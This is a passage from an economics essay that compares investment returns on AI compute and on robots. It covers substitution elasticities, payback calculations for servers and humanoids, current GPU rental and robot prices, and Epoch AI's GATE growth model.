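With an elasticity of 0.6 between the clusters and no license fee, compute would end up with 32 percent of the stock and 63 percent of investment. The higher elasticity of 1.2 reduces compute's shares because compute is more expensive to hold than robots, and owners can more easily use robots instead. This effect would reverse if compute became cheap enough to offset its faster depreciation, but compute does not get cheaper over time in this model.

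Wossnig cites no estimate for the value of 1.2, but reasons that an economy can shift between goods that need mostly routine work and goods that need mostly cognitive work more easily than it can swap machines for workers in producing either kind. This is plausible for an economy choosing what to produce, but less so for a building site, where concrete still has to be poured however good the plan is.

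### Physical work as a compute problem

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about returns to compute. The paper describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that enough compute can perform every kind of work. The economy completes an amount X = L + Q/α of each task, where L is human labor, Q is the compute assigned to the task and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. As total compute grows, machines take over all the work that growth requires, and output then grows at the same rate as compute. The value of an additional unit of compute declines during the transition but levels off above zero.

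In Restrepo's model, saturation does not occur, because compute can expand every essential input, including physical work. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the work needs, and where appropriate treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy. Robots are never a separate purchase. Total compute also grows at a rate set outside the model, so nobody has to choose between buying a server and buying a robot.

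Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that physical work is harder to automate than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that movement and perception, which are easy for people, are harder for machines than mathematics. In Bara's numerical example, it takes 10^14 arithmetic operations to replace an hour of cognitive work and 10^21 to replace an hour of physical work. The economy needs a billion hours of work a year and starts with computing capacity of 10^22 operations a year, which grows by about 22 percent annually.

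Automating all the cognitive work takes 10^23 operations a year, a level that compute reaches after 11.5 years. Automating the physical work takes 10^30, which it reaches after about 92 years. The gap of about 81 years depends only on the cost ratio of ten million and the growth rate of compute, and it is very sensitive to both:

| Physical work's compute cost relative to cognitive work's | Annual growth of compute | Years between the two dates |
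|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 22% | 81 |
| 100 | 22% | 23 |
| 10 million | 200% | 15 |
| 100 | 200% | 4 |

Bara estimates that advanced reasoning takes 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second and dexterous physical work takes 10^15 to 10^18, which is compatible with either cost ratio. The example uses the widest gap these ranges allow. The 200 percent growth rate is closer to the estimate of recent US growth in *Measuring the AI Economy*. The example also leaves out better algorithms, which would make both dates earlier.

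Bara also estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but uses it as capacity per year in the example. At 10^22 operations per second, the economy could automate the cognitive work immediately and the physical work in about six years. The example therefore illustrates how a cost gap delays automation, but its dates are not usable.

A robot needs a body as well as compute to control it, but Bara's model, like Restrepo's, treats robot bodies as free. Bara suggests that investing in physical productivity, such as better tools and exoskeletons, may earn more than adding more compute. This can't be tested in the model, which doesn't include such investment.

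When people do all the physical work, the effect of compute growth on output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work. Bara uses the same kind of production function as Erdil and Besiroglu, with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights on the two kinds of work. If people keep doing all the physical work and their number and productivity do not change, compute growth of 20 percent a year still produces output growth of 10 percent a year. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, output growth would eventually stop.

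### Weak links and self-sufficient industries

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the logic of complements to the whole economy. They call tasks weak links when the tasks that improve slowest hold back total output. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a given share of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − share))^(σ/(1−σ)).

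Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, and if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only 2 percent. Cognitive labor accounts for an estimated third of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50 percent. The gain from cognitive labor would be 14 percent with an elasticity of 0.25 and 238 percent with an elasticity of 0.75.

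Under the formula, once cognitive work becomes infinitely productive, another dollar of compute for it earns nothing. The other inputs used to receive two-thirds of GDP and now receive all of a GDP that is 50 percent larger, so they earn 2.25 times as much as before. Machines that do physical work would share in that increase even if they had not improved.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity in tasks done by machines has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than productivity in tasks done by people. Yet if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity in the US private business sector would not have grown since then. Making machines better at tasks they already did was worth little unless machines also took on new ones. By the same reasoning, adding compute to cognitive work that AI already does should eventually be worth less than extending automation to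 physical work.

The size of the historical effect is uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines performed in each period, and they expect their numbers to change. Even if automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, stopping it in 1950 would have eliminated at least 45 percent of productivity growth. In their simulations of the future, which are based on the same history, growth speeds up for 75 years, but so slowly that output in 2040 is only 4 percent above its previous trend.

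A common reply to the bottleneck argument is that an automated group of industries can grow without the rest of the economy. If mines, steelworks, power plants, chip fabs and robot factories obtained everything they needed from one another, a shortage of hairdressers or therapists would not slow them down. GDP might still grow slowly, because consumers would spend a growing share of their income on the services that remained scarce, but the group's physical output could keep doubling.

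Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work makes this reply more precise. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth requires either ever more of it or an ever higher price for it. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount and value of the work stay bounded. Restrepo suggests energy, logistics and maintaining infrastructure as examples of bottlenecks, and hospitality, the arts and customer support as examples of supplementary work. Averaging over all tasks in the economy with an elasticity below 1, as Jones and Tonetti do, makes every task a bottleneck by assumption.

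The reply works only if the group is self-sufficient, and industries use many inputs. If people must still do work that accounts for 5 percent of the group's costs, the weak-link formula applies inside the group. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed number of those workers, the group could expand at most twentyfold. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double roughly once a year. At that pace, growing twentyfold would take a little over four years, but the group's growth would start to slow before then. If the human share were 1 percent, the limit would be a hundredfold.

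The group could ease those limits by hiring people who had lost office jobs or, while it was still small, by buying the missing parts and services from the rest of the economy. Rising prices for the last human tasks would also make automating them more profitable.

So weak links elsewhere need not stop an industrial buildout. But compute still faces diminishing returns, because data centers alone cannot form a self-sufficient group. They need power plants, fabs and construction, and those industries would need physical automation to grow without more workers.

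### Evidence on the elasticity

Kording and Marinescu lack direct evidence for their elasticity of substitution of 0.6, so they take it from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval's estimates for capital and labor range from 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti cite surveys of the wider literature with a median of about 0.5. They add that these figures should overstate the elasticity between tasks, because firms respond to changes in wages partly by automating more tasks.

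Applying these capital-labor estimates to compute and robots requires treating capital as the physical input and labor as intelligence. Factory workers, however, supply both physical work and judgment, so when a firm replaces a machine operator with a better machine, the measured elasticity reflects the replacement of both. The estimates therefore give some reason to expect compute and robots to be complements, but they do not determine the elasticity between them precisely.

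Kording and Marinescu also point to the modest effects of earlier information technology and of chatbots. Computers and communications equipment added no more than about 1 percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. In late 2024, generative AI saved US workers about 1.4 percent of their working time on average. The chatbot figure is weak evidence of saturation, since most workers were not using the tools and those tools could do far less than current AI agents. These limits could explain the small saving without any shortage of physical capital.

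The share of income that goes to computers is a more relevant measure for the models. Jones and Tonetti report that it rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent of US private business income during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs were above 1, cheaper computing should have increased its share of income. The decline suggests that computing and other inputs are complements.

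The decline is small, however. According to Kording and Marinescu, the price of computation halves every two years, which compounds to about a thousandfold drop over two decades. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no new uses for computers, that drop would have cut computers' share of income from 4.3 percent to less than 0.2 percent. A fall to 3.0 percent implies an elasticity of about 0.95.

Smartphones, online shopping and cloud services gave computers new tasks after 2000, which would have kept their income share up even if the elasticity for any fixed set of tasks was much lower. An investor deciding how much compute to buy should also expect new uses, so the higher figure may be the better guide over decades. In Kording and Marinescu's model, an elasticity of 0.95 makes the output ceiling too high to reach, but the crossover remains because the relative return on compute still falls almost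 in proportion as compute becomes more abundant.

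## What one server and one robot earn

The elasticity of substitution determines how fast returns fall as the number of machines grows. The initial return depends on what a single machine costs and what it can do. In Part 1 of the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that one robot or one server would pay for itself within weeks, assuming AI that can do any job a person can.

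### The payback calculation

The body of a humanoid robot needs roughly the same parts as a car, and Binder uses a mass-production price of $30,000. If the robot works nearly all the time and each hour of its work is worth $30, it earns about $260,000 over the 8,760 hours in a year. At that rate, it earns back its price in about six weeks.

The server has eight GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI computing, and costs about $275,000. Its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and networking brings the total to about $425,000. It delivers about 30 PFLOP/s, or 30 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, and Binder assumes that 1 PFLOP/s can match a human brain. The payback then takes three steps:

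- The server does the work of 30 people around the clock.
- At $30 an hour, that work is worth 30 × 8,760 × $30, or about $7.9 million a year.
- Dividing $425,000 by $7.9 million gives 0.054 years, or 20 days.

Binder gives the payback as about a week, but these inputs give nearly three weeks. Counting the server without the data center still gives 13 days. Using the $70,000 a year that an appendix assumes for a full-time worker, rather than the $60,000 that $30 an hour implies, gives 17 days. For the payback to take a week, the work would have to be worth about $84 an hour. Some professionals earn that, but the robot calculation doesn't use that wage.

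Electricity makes little difference. The server draws about 12 kilowatts and the robot about one, so at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour they cost roughly $8,400 and $700 a year to power. Even with the longer payback, the server is the better investment, because it earns about $19 a year per dollar spent, compared with about $9 for the robot.

### When the robot comes out ahead

The server's lead depends on how much computing a human brain does, which is very uncertain. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considered 1 PFLOP/s plausibly sufficient but gave a range spanning four orders of magnitude. If 1 PFLOP/s is in the middle, the range runs from 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s. A server would pay for itself in five hours at the low end and in more than five years at the high end.

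The price of robots is uncertain too. The table shows which machine repays its cost sooner under different assumptions, with all work still worth $30 an hour.

| Computing needed per worker | Server payback | Compared with a $30,000 robot (6 weeks) | Compared with a $100,000 robot (20 weeks) | Compared with a $300,000 robot (14 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 PFLOP/s | 3 weeks | Server | Server | Server |
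| 10 PFLOP/s | 28 weeks | Robot | Robot | Server |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 5.4 years | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| 1,000 PFLOP/s | 54 years | Robot | Robot | Robot |

On Binder's figures, 1 PFLOP/s of compute costs about $14,200. The ranking reverses when the compute needed per worker costs as much as the robot, which happens at 2.1 PFLOP/s for a $30,000 robot, 7.1 for a $100,000 robot and 21 for a $300,000 robot. The cheapest robot would therefore rank above the server if the brain estimate were too low by a little more than a factor of two. Above about 53 PFLOP/s, the server would earn less than its user cost, which an earlier example put at 35 cents on the dollar.

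Better chips and software have the opposite effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can generate 30 times as much AI text per second on current leading models as the older Hopper chips did a year before. Binder's server uses Hopper chips, so a gain of that size could offset a brain estimate that was 30 times too low.

The table is too favorable to robots, however, because it leaves out the compute that controls them. If a robot needs as much computing as an office worker, its owner has to buy that compute and a body as well. At equal hourly pay the server then always wins, because the same compute could do office work without a body. The robot earns more per dollar only if physical work pays better than cognitive work. If B is the price of the body and c is the cost of compute for one worker, the two investments earn the same when

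physical pay / cognitive pay = 1 + B/c.

| Computing needed per worker | Pay ratio for a $30,000 body | Pay ratio for a $100,000 body | Pay ratio for a $300,000 body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 PFLOP/s | 3.1 | 8.1 | 22 |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 PFLOP/s | 1.002 | 1.007 | 1.02 |

Physical work needs to pay only slightly more than office work to justify buying a robot body when compute needs are high, because the body is then a small part of the total cost. If compute needs are low, office work is so cheap to automate that physical work must pay several times as much.

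Adding servers would itself create such a premium for physical work by making cognitive work abundant. With Kording and Marinescu's elasticity of 0.6 and equal initial pay for both kinds of work, cognitive work would have to double relative to physical work before a $30,000 robot body became worthwhile at 1 PFLOP/s per worker. It would have to grow 3.5-fold for a $100,000 body and more than sixfold for a $300,000 body.

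Real robots may need much more or much less compute than office work does. A welding arm that repeats a programmed motion needs hardly any, so the first table describes it better. But Bara's range for dexterous physical work is 1 to 1,000 PFLOP/s, far above the paper's range for reasoning. If that range is right, dexterous robots would need a larger pay premium than the second table gives.

### Why only the first machines earn this much

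The payback figures assume that an additional hour of work is still worth $30 no matter how many machines are doing it. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so one server replaces about 131 employees. Matching the US labor force of about 170 million people would take 1.3 million servers, costing about $550 billion. If 40 percent of the jobs are physical, it would also take about 15.5 million robot bodies, costing another $470 billion. Investors could therefore double the US labor supply for a little over $1 trillion, and wages would not stay at $30 an hour.

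How far wages fall depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and other capital. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where this elasticity is 1, doubling the labor supply lowers wages by 19 percent, and a tenfold increase halves them. Even after the tenfold increase, a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in 12 weeks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting shares of income, that increase would cut wages by 93 percent and lengthen the payback to about a year and a half.

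In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar calculate that a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average laborer would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in about five months. But they do not expect the number of robots to double every five months, because today's robot prices reflect the use of existing factories. An owner who normally spreads a factory's cost over ten years would have to recover it ten times as fast if the robot population doubled every year. Building factories in a hurry also costs more. Together, these effects lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, although cheap AI labor in robot production might bring it back to about one.

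Binder expects machinery to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid one another for equipment and construction workers. A $30,000 robot could therefore cost considerably more during that period.

### What servers earn now

A server with eight GPUs currently earns its owner about $140,000 a year, far less than $7.9 million. Binder calculates the lower figure in an appendix, using a market rent of $2.50 an hour for each H100, a Hopper chip, and assuming that customers rent 80 percent of the available time. At that rate, the server takes three years to repay its cost.

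Recent prices lead to a similar result. A compilation by IntuitionLabs (2026) puts an eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026, in line with Binder's $275,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 and 80 percent occupancy, the server earns about $154,000 a year and pays back its purchase price in 2.8 years, before running costs.

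At that rent, 1 PFLOP/s costs 73 cents an hour. If it could do $30 of work an hour, customers would bid the rent up until most of the difference disappeared. So either today's AI falls well short of a human worker, or matching one takes much more than 1 PFLOP/s, and probably both are true. The rent also limits how much computing a robot can use profitably. At 41 PFLOP/s, computing would cost the entire $30 an hour that the robot earns.

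Whether $154,000 a year is a good return depends on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. With the up-front cost spread over the equipment's life, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, or 22 cents per dollar invested. Epoch AI calculates that the annual total would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Those totals are 34 and 18 cents per dollar invested. The H100 server earns 36 cents per dollar, which covers its costs in all three cases, though barely if it lasts three years.

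Newer chips earn more. The rental price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was $9.52 an hour on November 28, according to EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). IntuitionLabs gives a purchase price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. If the rest of the server and data center doubles the cost, as it roughly does for the H100, a B200 rented 80 percent of the time earns back that cost in 11 to 18 months.

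Those rents may not last as long as the chips, so returns depend heavily on the type of contract. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, modeled a company that buys GB300s, another Blackwell product, and rents them out. In July 2026 a one-year contract paid about $6.75 an hour and a six-year contract about $4.00. In their model, renting a year at a time, with rents falling over the project's life, yields an annual return of 40.7 percent. The return drops to 25.4 percent if the company gives Nvidia a share of its revenue in exchange for guaranteed minimum rents. If the company can't find customers and has to rely on the guarantee, the return is about zero or slightly negative.

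Rents for the newest chips have mostly risen. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised rent for chips released since 2024 at $2.12 an hour in October 2024 and $5.45 in November 2026. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which chips and providers were on the market. Over the same period, rents for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

Estimated prices for long contracts nevertheless imply that rents will fall. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), by the GPU rental price tracker Ornn Data, estimates what customers would pay for contracts of different lengths. Its figures imply that rents in the fourth and fifth years will be 47 percent of the current one-month rent for the H100 and 31 percent for the B200. That is a decline of roughly 17 to 25 percent a year, close to the price falls for computing hardware in the earlier user-cost examples.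 The contract prices are analysts' estimates, not offers a buyer could accept.

Physical wear explains little of the decline. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a research cluster whose operators replaced 0.36 percent of their A100s and 0.82 percent of their H100s a year. Google and Microsoft have retired earlier chips from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, while the chips still worked. Demand for old chips can also stay strong. Ornn Data finds that the share of available A100s rented out rose from 74 to 90 percent between March and September 2026, more than six years after Nvidia announced the chip.

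New supply has begun to lower some rents. In November 2026, contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, attributes the fall to several large blocks of new capacity rather than weak demand. Elon Musk responded that rents were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs and were still rising sharply for large, fast-connected ones.

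### What robots cost and can do now

A $30,000 humanoid robot is already on the market. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of about $85,000 in 2023 and $25,000 in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). Binder puts the company's child-sized G1 at around $13,500 and reports that Tesla is aiming to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Unitree's R1 starts at 29,900 yuan, a little over $4,000, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*.

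Unitree's average price fell by about half each year, but this overstates how quickly a given robot became cheaper. The company introduced the smaller G1 in 2024 and the R1 in 2025, so each year's average covers a different mix of models. The 2023 average may also cover very few sales. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports total sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025 and shipments of more than 5,500 in 2025 alone. If sales and shipments match, Unitree sold at most about 130 in the previous two years.

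Forethought cites a broader estimate from Goldman Sachs that robot costs recently fell by 40 percent a year. The bank had previously forecast a fall of only 15 to 20 percent. At 40 percent, a firm that waits a year to buy a $25,000 robot saves $10,000. If the robot also loses 20 percent of its value to wear and investors require a 5 percent return, its user cost is 65 percent of its price, or about $16,000 a year.

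At $30 an hour, the robot would cover that by doing about 540 hours of a person's work a year, roughly a quarter of a full-time job. A robot capable of ordinary manual work could easily do that much, so price is not the main reason humanoids are still rare in factories.

Robot owners seldom publish how many hours their machines work, how often they break down or how soon they pay for themselves, so the six-week payback is hard to check against experience. The payback time is sensitive to hours, speed and supervision. A $30,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed takes a year to pay for itself, or two years if one $30-an-hour employee has to supervise every four robots.

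Industrial robots do useful work at scale, mostly in settings that people have arranged for them. About 4.7 million were in operation in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026). At a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, robot arms weld, cut, assemble and inspect. The factory makes about 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers, but people still monitor and control production. Software now makes it easier to give a robot a new job. Foxconn, for example, took robots that had attached the iPhone's home button and reprogrammed them to install microchips.

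General-purpose robots can do much less. Binder reports that AI-controlled machines can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Unitree's humanoids are best known for running, dancing and martial arts, and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that their makers hope they will eventually work in factories and homes. None of this shows that a robot can replace a typical builder, mechanic or warehouse worker for a full shift, let alone for 8,760 hours a year. Hernández Dalas likewise concludes that Unitree's filing is evidence of a serious hardware business but does not yet justify humanoids in industry.

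Binder argues that the main obstacle is control rather than hardware. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery, so mechanical bodies can do skilled work when something competent directs them. Unitree's spending plans are consistent with this, though they also cover hardware. The company intends to put about 85 percent of the 4.2 billion yuan from its share sale into research on AI models and robot bodies, and the rest into a factory, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026).

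## GATE, a growth model that optimizes spending on compute and other capital

Today's GPU rents and robot prices reveal little about investments whose main payoff is AI that does not exist yet. Epoch AI built a growth model around that payoff, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), and released it in March 2025. It covers the world economy from 2025 onward. Spending on compute makes AI more capable, more capable AI takes over more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's model took the saving rate and the split between compute and other capital as inputs, whereas in *GATE* a social planner chooses both for every year, with full knowledge of how automation will unfold.

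### What the planner maximizes

Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, compute hardware, hardware research, software research and conventional capital. The budget constraint is

L × c + X_Q + R_H + R_S + X_K ≤ Y,

where Y is output, L is the number of people and c is consumption per person. X_Q and X_K are spending on compute hardware and conventional capital, and R_H and R_S are spending on hardware and software research. The planner also decides how much of the existing compute trains new AI systems and how much runs them.

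The objective is to maximize

∫₀^∞ e^(−(β − n)t) × [c^(1−η) − 1]/(1 − η) dt.

Here β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5 percent a year by default) and n is population growth (0.25 percent). The parameter η, set to 1.45, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption per person doubles, another dollar of consumption adds 37 percent as much welfare as before.

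Fast growth makes the planner less willing to save. An extra dollar benefits people less when they are richer, so an investment has to earn a net return of β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. This required return is 5 percent when consumption per person is constant and 34 percent when it grows by 20 percent a year.

### How compute becomes output

World output is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ.

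K is conventional capital, with a weight α of 0.35, and F is a factor that nobody can expand, such as land. Its weight μ is zero by default, so it usually plays no part. The level of technology A stays constant. T combines all the labor tasks in the economy:

T = [∫₀¹ T_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ).

GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which means an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. This makes tasks complements, so the ones that only people can do limit how much the others add to output.

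If AI cannot do task i, the amount done is L_i, the number of people assigned to it. If AI can do it, the amount is L_i + N_i, where N_i is the number of AI workers. N_i equals the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to match one person's output, which ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. A dollar of hardware initially provides 10^18 operations a year, so the hardware needed to match one person costs a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest.

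Training determines which tasks AI can do. The model starts with AI able to do 10 percent of tasks, and by default, training a system that can do them all takes 10^36.5 operations of effective compute. Running a system for longer on each problem can replace some of the training. Even so, under the default settings, the largest training run must grow at least 200-fold before AI can do any additional task, and about 200 million-fold before it can do every task. This growth is measured in effective compute, so better algorithms supply part of it.

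### Where a dollar can go

The two capital stocks change according to

- dQ/dt = H × I_Q − δ_Q × Q
- dK/dt = I_K − δ_K × K

Q is the stock of compute in operations per year, and H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides. I_Q and I_K are the dollar values of the equipment that arrives, net of adjustment costs. Compute depreciates at 30 percent a year and conventional capital at 6.5 percent.

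With the default starting values, a dollar has quite different effects depending on where the planner puts it:

- Spent on consumption, it raises welfare at once and leaves nothing behind.
- Spent on conventional capital, it adds about 8.6 cents a year to output, or 2.1 cents after depreciation.
- Spent on hardware for running AI, it adds AI workers to tasks that AI can already do. These are few at first, and the remaining human tasks limit how much the extra workers add.
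- Spent on hardware for training, it adds nothing to output right away but increases the share of tasks that AI will be able to do.
- Spent on hardware research, it increases the computing power that later purchases provide.
- Spent on software research, it makes every chip more productive, including those already installed.

Software research initially looks cheap compared with hardware research. Doubling software research from $5 billion to $10 billion a year raises the rate of software progress from 70 to 77 percent a year. Doubling hardware research costs another $100 billion and raises the rate of hardware progress only from 27.5 to about 30 percent. Returns to both shrink as ideas get harder to find and as the technology nears its assumed limits.

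The 30 percent depreciation rate for compute is probably too high. Epoch AI bases it on failures in Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 and whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years. Zeoli's replacement rates for newer chips are below 1 percent a year. The rate also covers obsolescence, which the rise in H already captures, so the model counts at least part of it twice. A lower rate would make compute even more attractive in the results.

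### What it costs to expand quickly

For conventional capital, the adjustment cost grows with the square of investment:

X_K = I_K + a_K × I_K²/(2K).

If a_K is at its default of one year and the stock of conventional capital is $450 trillion, adding $45 trillion in a year costs $47.25 trillion. Doubling the stock in a year costs $675 trillion, or $1.50 for each dollar of new capital.

Costs rise much faster for compute, because chip production depends on specialized suppliers and on fabs that take about two years to build:

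X_Q = Q/(χ × a_Q × H) × [(1 + a_Q × H × I_Q/Q)^χ − 1].

The defaults are a_Q = 2 years and χ = 4. The table shows what the planner pays, on average, for a dollar's worth of each kind of capital.

| Additions in one year, as a share of the stock | Conventional capital | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 30% | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10 |
| 300% | $2.50 | $100 |

In GATE, just replacing the 30 percent of compute that wears out each year costs more than twice the list price. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, investing an amount equal to the whole stock in one year loses about 70 percent to quadratic adjustment costs. But under the formula, the loss is only 27 percent for conventional capital and 63 percent for compute, which has steeper adjustment costs.

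### Why the planner buys compute before it produces much

The first few years of compute purchases yield little output, but they bring full automation closer. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute this early spending to how valuable full automation would be. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. If automation worth $50 trillion a year is due in ten years, getting it one year sooner is worth about $31 trillion today at a 5 percent discount rate, and still $8 trillion at 20 percent.

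A planner who counts everyone's consumption gains from having more labor, but not from wages passing from workers to the owners of chips. In GATE's production function, doubling the amount of labor in every task raises world output by 57 percent, or about $63 trillion a year, so $50 trillion is a reasonable order of magnitude for the gain.

Waiting also has an advantage, because at the default starting rates research more than doubles each year the effective compute that a dollar buys. But adjustment costs make a late rush expensive. Ignoring depreciation and price falls, an owner with $100 of compute pays $30,000 to quadruple it in one year, but only $3,000 in total to double it in each of two years. A planner who knows that the economy will need vastly more compute therefore starts early and spreads out the expansion.

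### How much goes to AI

According to the announcement of *GATE*, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI under default settings. In Potlogea and Ho's runs three months later, the starting share is 24 percent, or about $25 trillion for 2025. The announcement also reports that investment in compute alone may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level when the announcement was published.

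Most of this money would go toward expanding the supply chain quickly rather than toward the chips themselves. The *GATE* paper cites an estimate that all the world's AI hardware could perform at most 3 × 10^29 operations a year, which is worth $300 billion at the model's starting price. If the planner spent $20 trillion on hardware in one year, the adjustment-cost formula implies that only about $570 billion worth of chips would arrive, or 3 cents' worth for each dollar. In the model, the other 97 cents are the cost of expanding so fast, though in a real market some of that would be profit for chipmakers. The share of output spent on AI is therefore a poor measure of how fast the compute stock grows.

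Epoch AI also provides optional settings that make the planner more cautious. One reduces the effect of research spending, to imitate firms that cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Potlogea and Ho reduce it tenfold and find that investment in 2025 barely changes, probably because most early spending goes to hardware. They then add investor uncertainty, with a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Together, the two changes lower the starting share from 24 percent to about 15 percent, still more than $16 trillion a year.

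In the default runs, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year once it does 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version that combined cautious settings with workers who can never switch tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI did 40 percent of tasks.

### How the split changes as automation advances

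At first the planner diverts resources from conventional capital. Replacing the capital that wears out costs about $29 trillion a year, or 27 percent of world output. Diverting that spending would reduce output by much less in the short term. If the planner replaced nothing for a year, the capital stock would shrink by 6.5 percent and output would fall by about 2.3 percent, or $2.6 trillion.

Part of this shift is unrelated to AI. Conventional capital starts with a net return of 2.1 percent, but the planner requires at least 5 percent. Even without AI, a planner with these settings would let the stock of conventional capital fall from $450 trillion to less than $300 trillion. The starting values describe today's economy, where savers accept lower returns than GATE's planner does.

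Rapid growth then delays the recovery. When consumption grows by 20 percent a year, conventional capital has to earn about 40 cents on the dollar to justify new investment, with 34 cents for the required return and 6.5 cents for depreciation. It earns only 8.6 cents at the start, so output per dollar of conventional capital has to rise almost fivefold. AI labor can raise it that much, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

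Once AI can do every task, labor tasks have a weight of 0.65 in the production function and conventional capital has a weight of 0.35, so under the equal-returns rule compute should receive roughly two-thirds of investment. With growth of 20 percent a year and the default depreciation rates, its share would be about 69 percent, ignoring adjustment costs and falling prices. Conventional capital's share therefore rises from very little at first to nearly a third.

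The planner also changes how it uses compute. Much of it goes to training early on, but training stops at full automation because its value in the model comes mainly from adding to the tasks AI can do. Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to make poor predictions close to and after that point, since training might still be useful for work that no human can do. If it is, compute should get a larger share of capital than the weights suggest.

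### What changes if robots are a separate stock

GATE's AI workers, like Erdil and Besiroglu's, need no bodies. The announcement of *GATE* says that AI would probably need robots and other equipment for some tasks, and that leaving them out causes some of the model's unrealistic predictions, including the immediate 20 percent share. GATE includes machinery in conventional capital, but buying more of it never lets AI take over a physical task. The model therefore cannot show when the next dollar should go to robots. The paper says that separating manual from cognitive tasks would take a lot of computation and be highly speculative, because good data on robotics is lacking.

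A simple way to add robots to the model would be to require a robot body as well as compute for each AI worker in a physical task. The number of these workers would then be limited by whichever ran out first, compute or bodies. If bodies ran out first, extra compute would add nothing to the task.

If 40 percent of tasks are physical and there are no robots, unlimited compute could do all the cognitive work while everyone moved into physical work. With GATE's default parameters and a fixed stock of conventional capital, output could then rise to at most 4.5 times its starting level, or 2.5 times if people could not change tasks. At 20 percent annual growth, the economy would reach the higher limit in about eight years, but growth would slow well before then. If 60 percent of tasks are physical, which may be more realistic because the world has hundreds of millions of farmers, the higher limit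 drops to 2.3 times.

As in Kording and Marinescu's model, the return on compute would fall as output approached that limit, so adding a robot stock would create the crossover that GATE lacks. It would also make heavy early investment in compute less attractive. If cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of wages, the gain from compute alone is about $30 trillion a year instead of $50 trillion, and the rest has to wait until robots can do the physical work.

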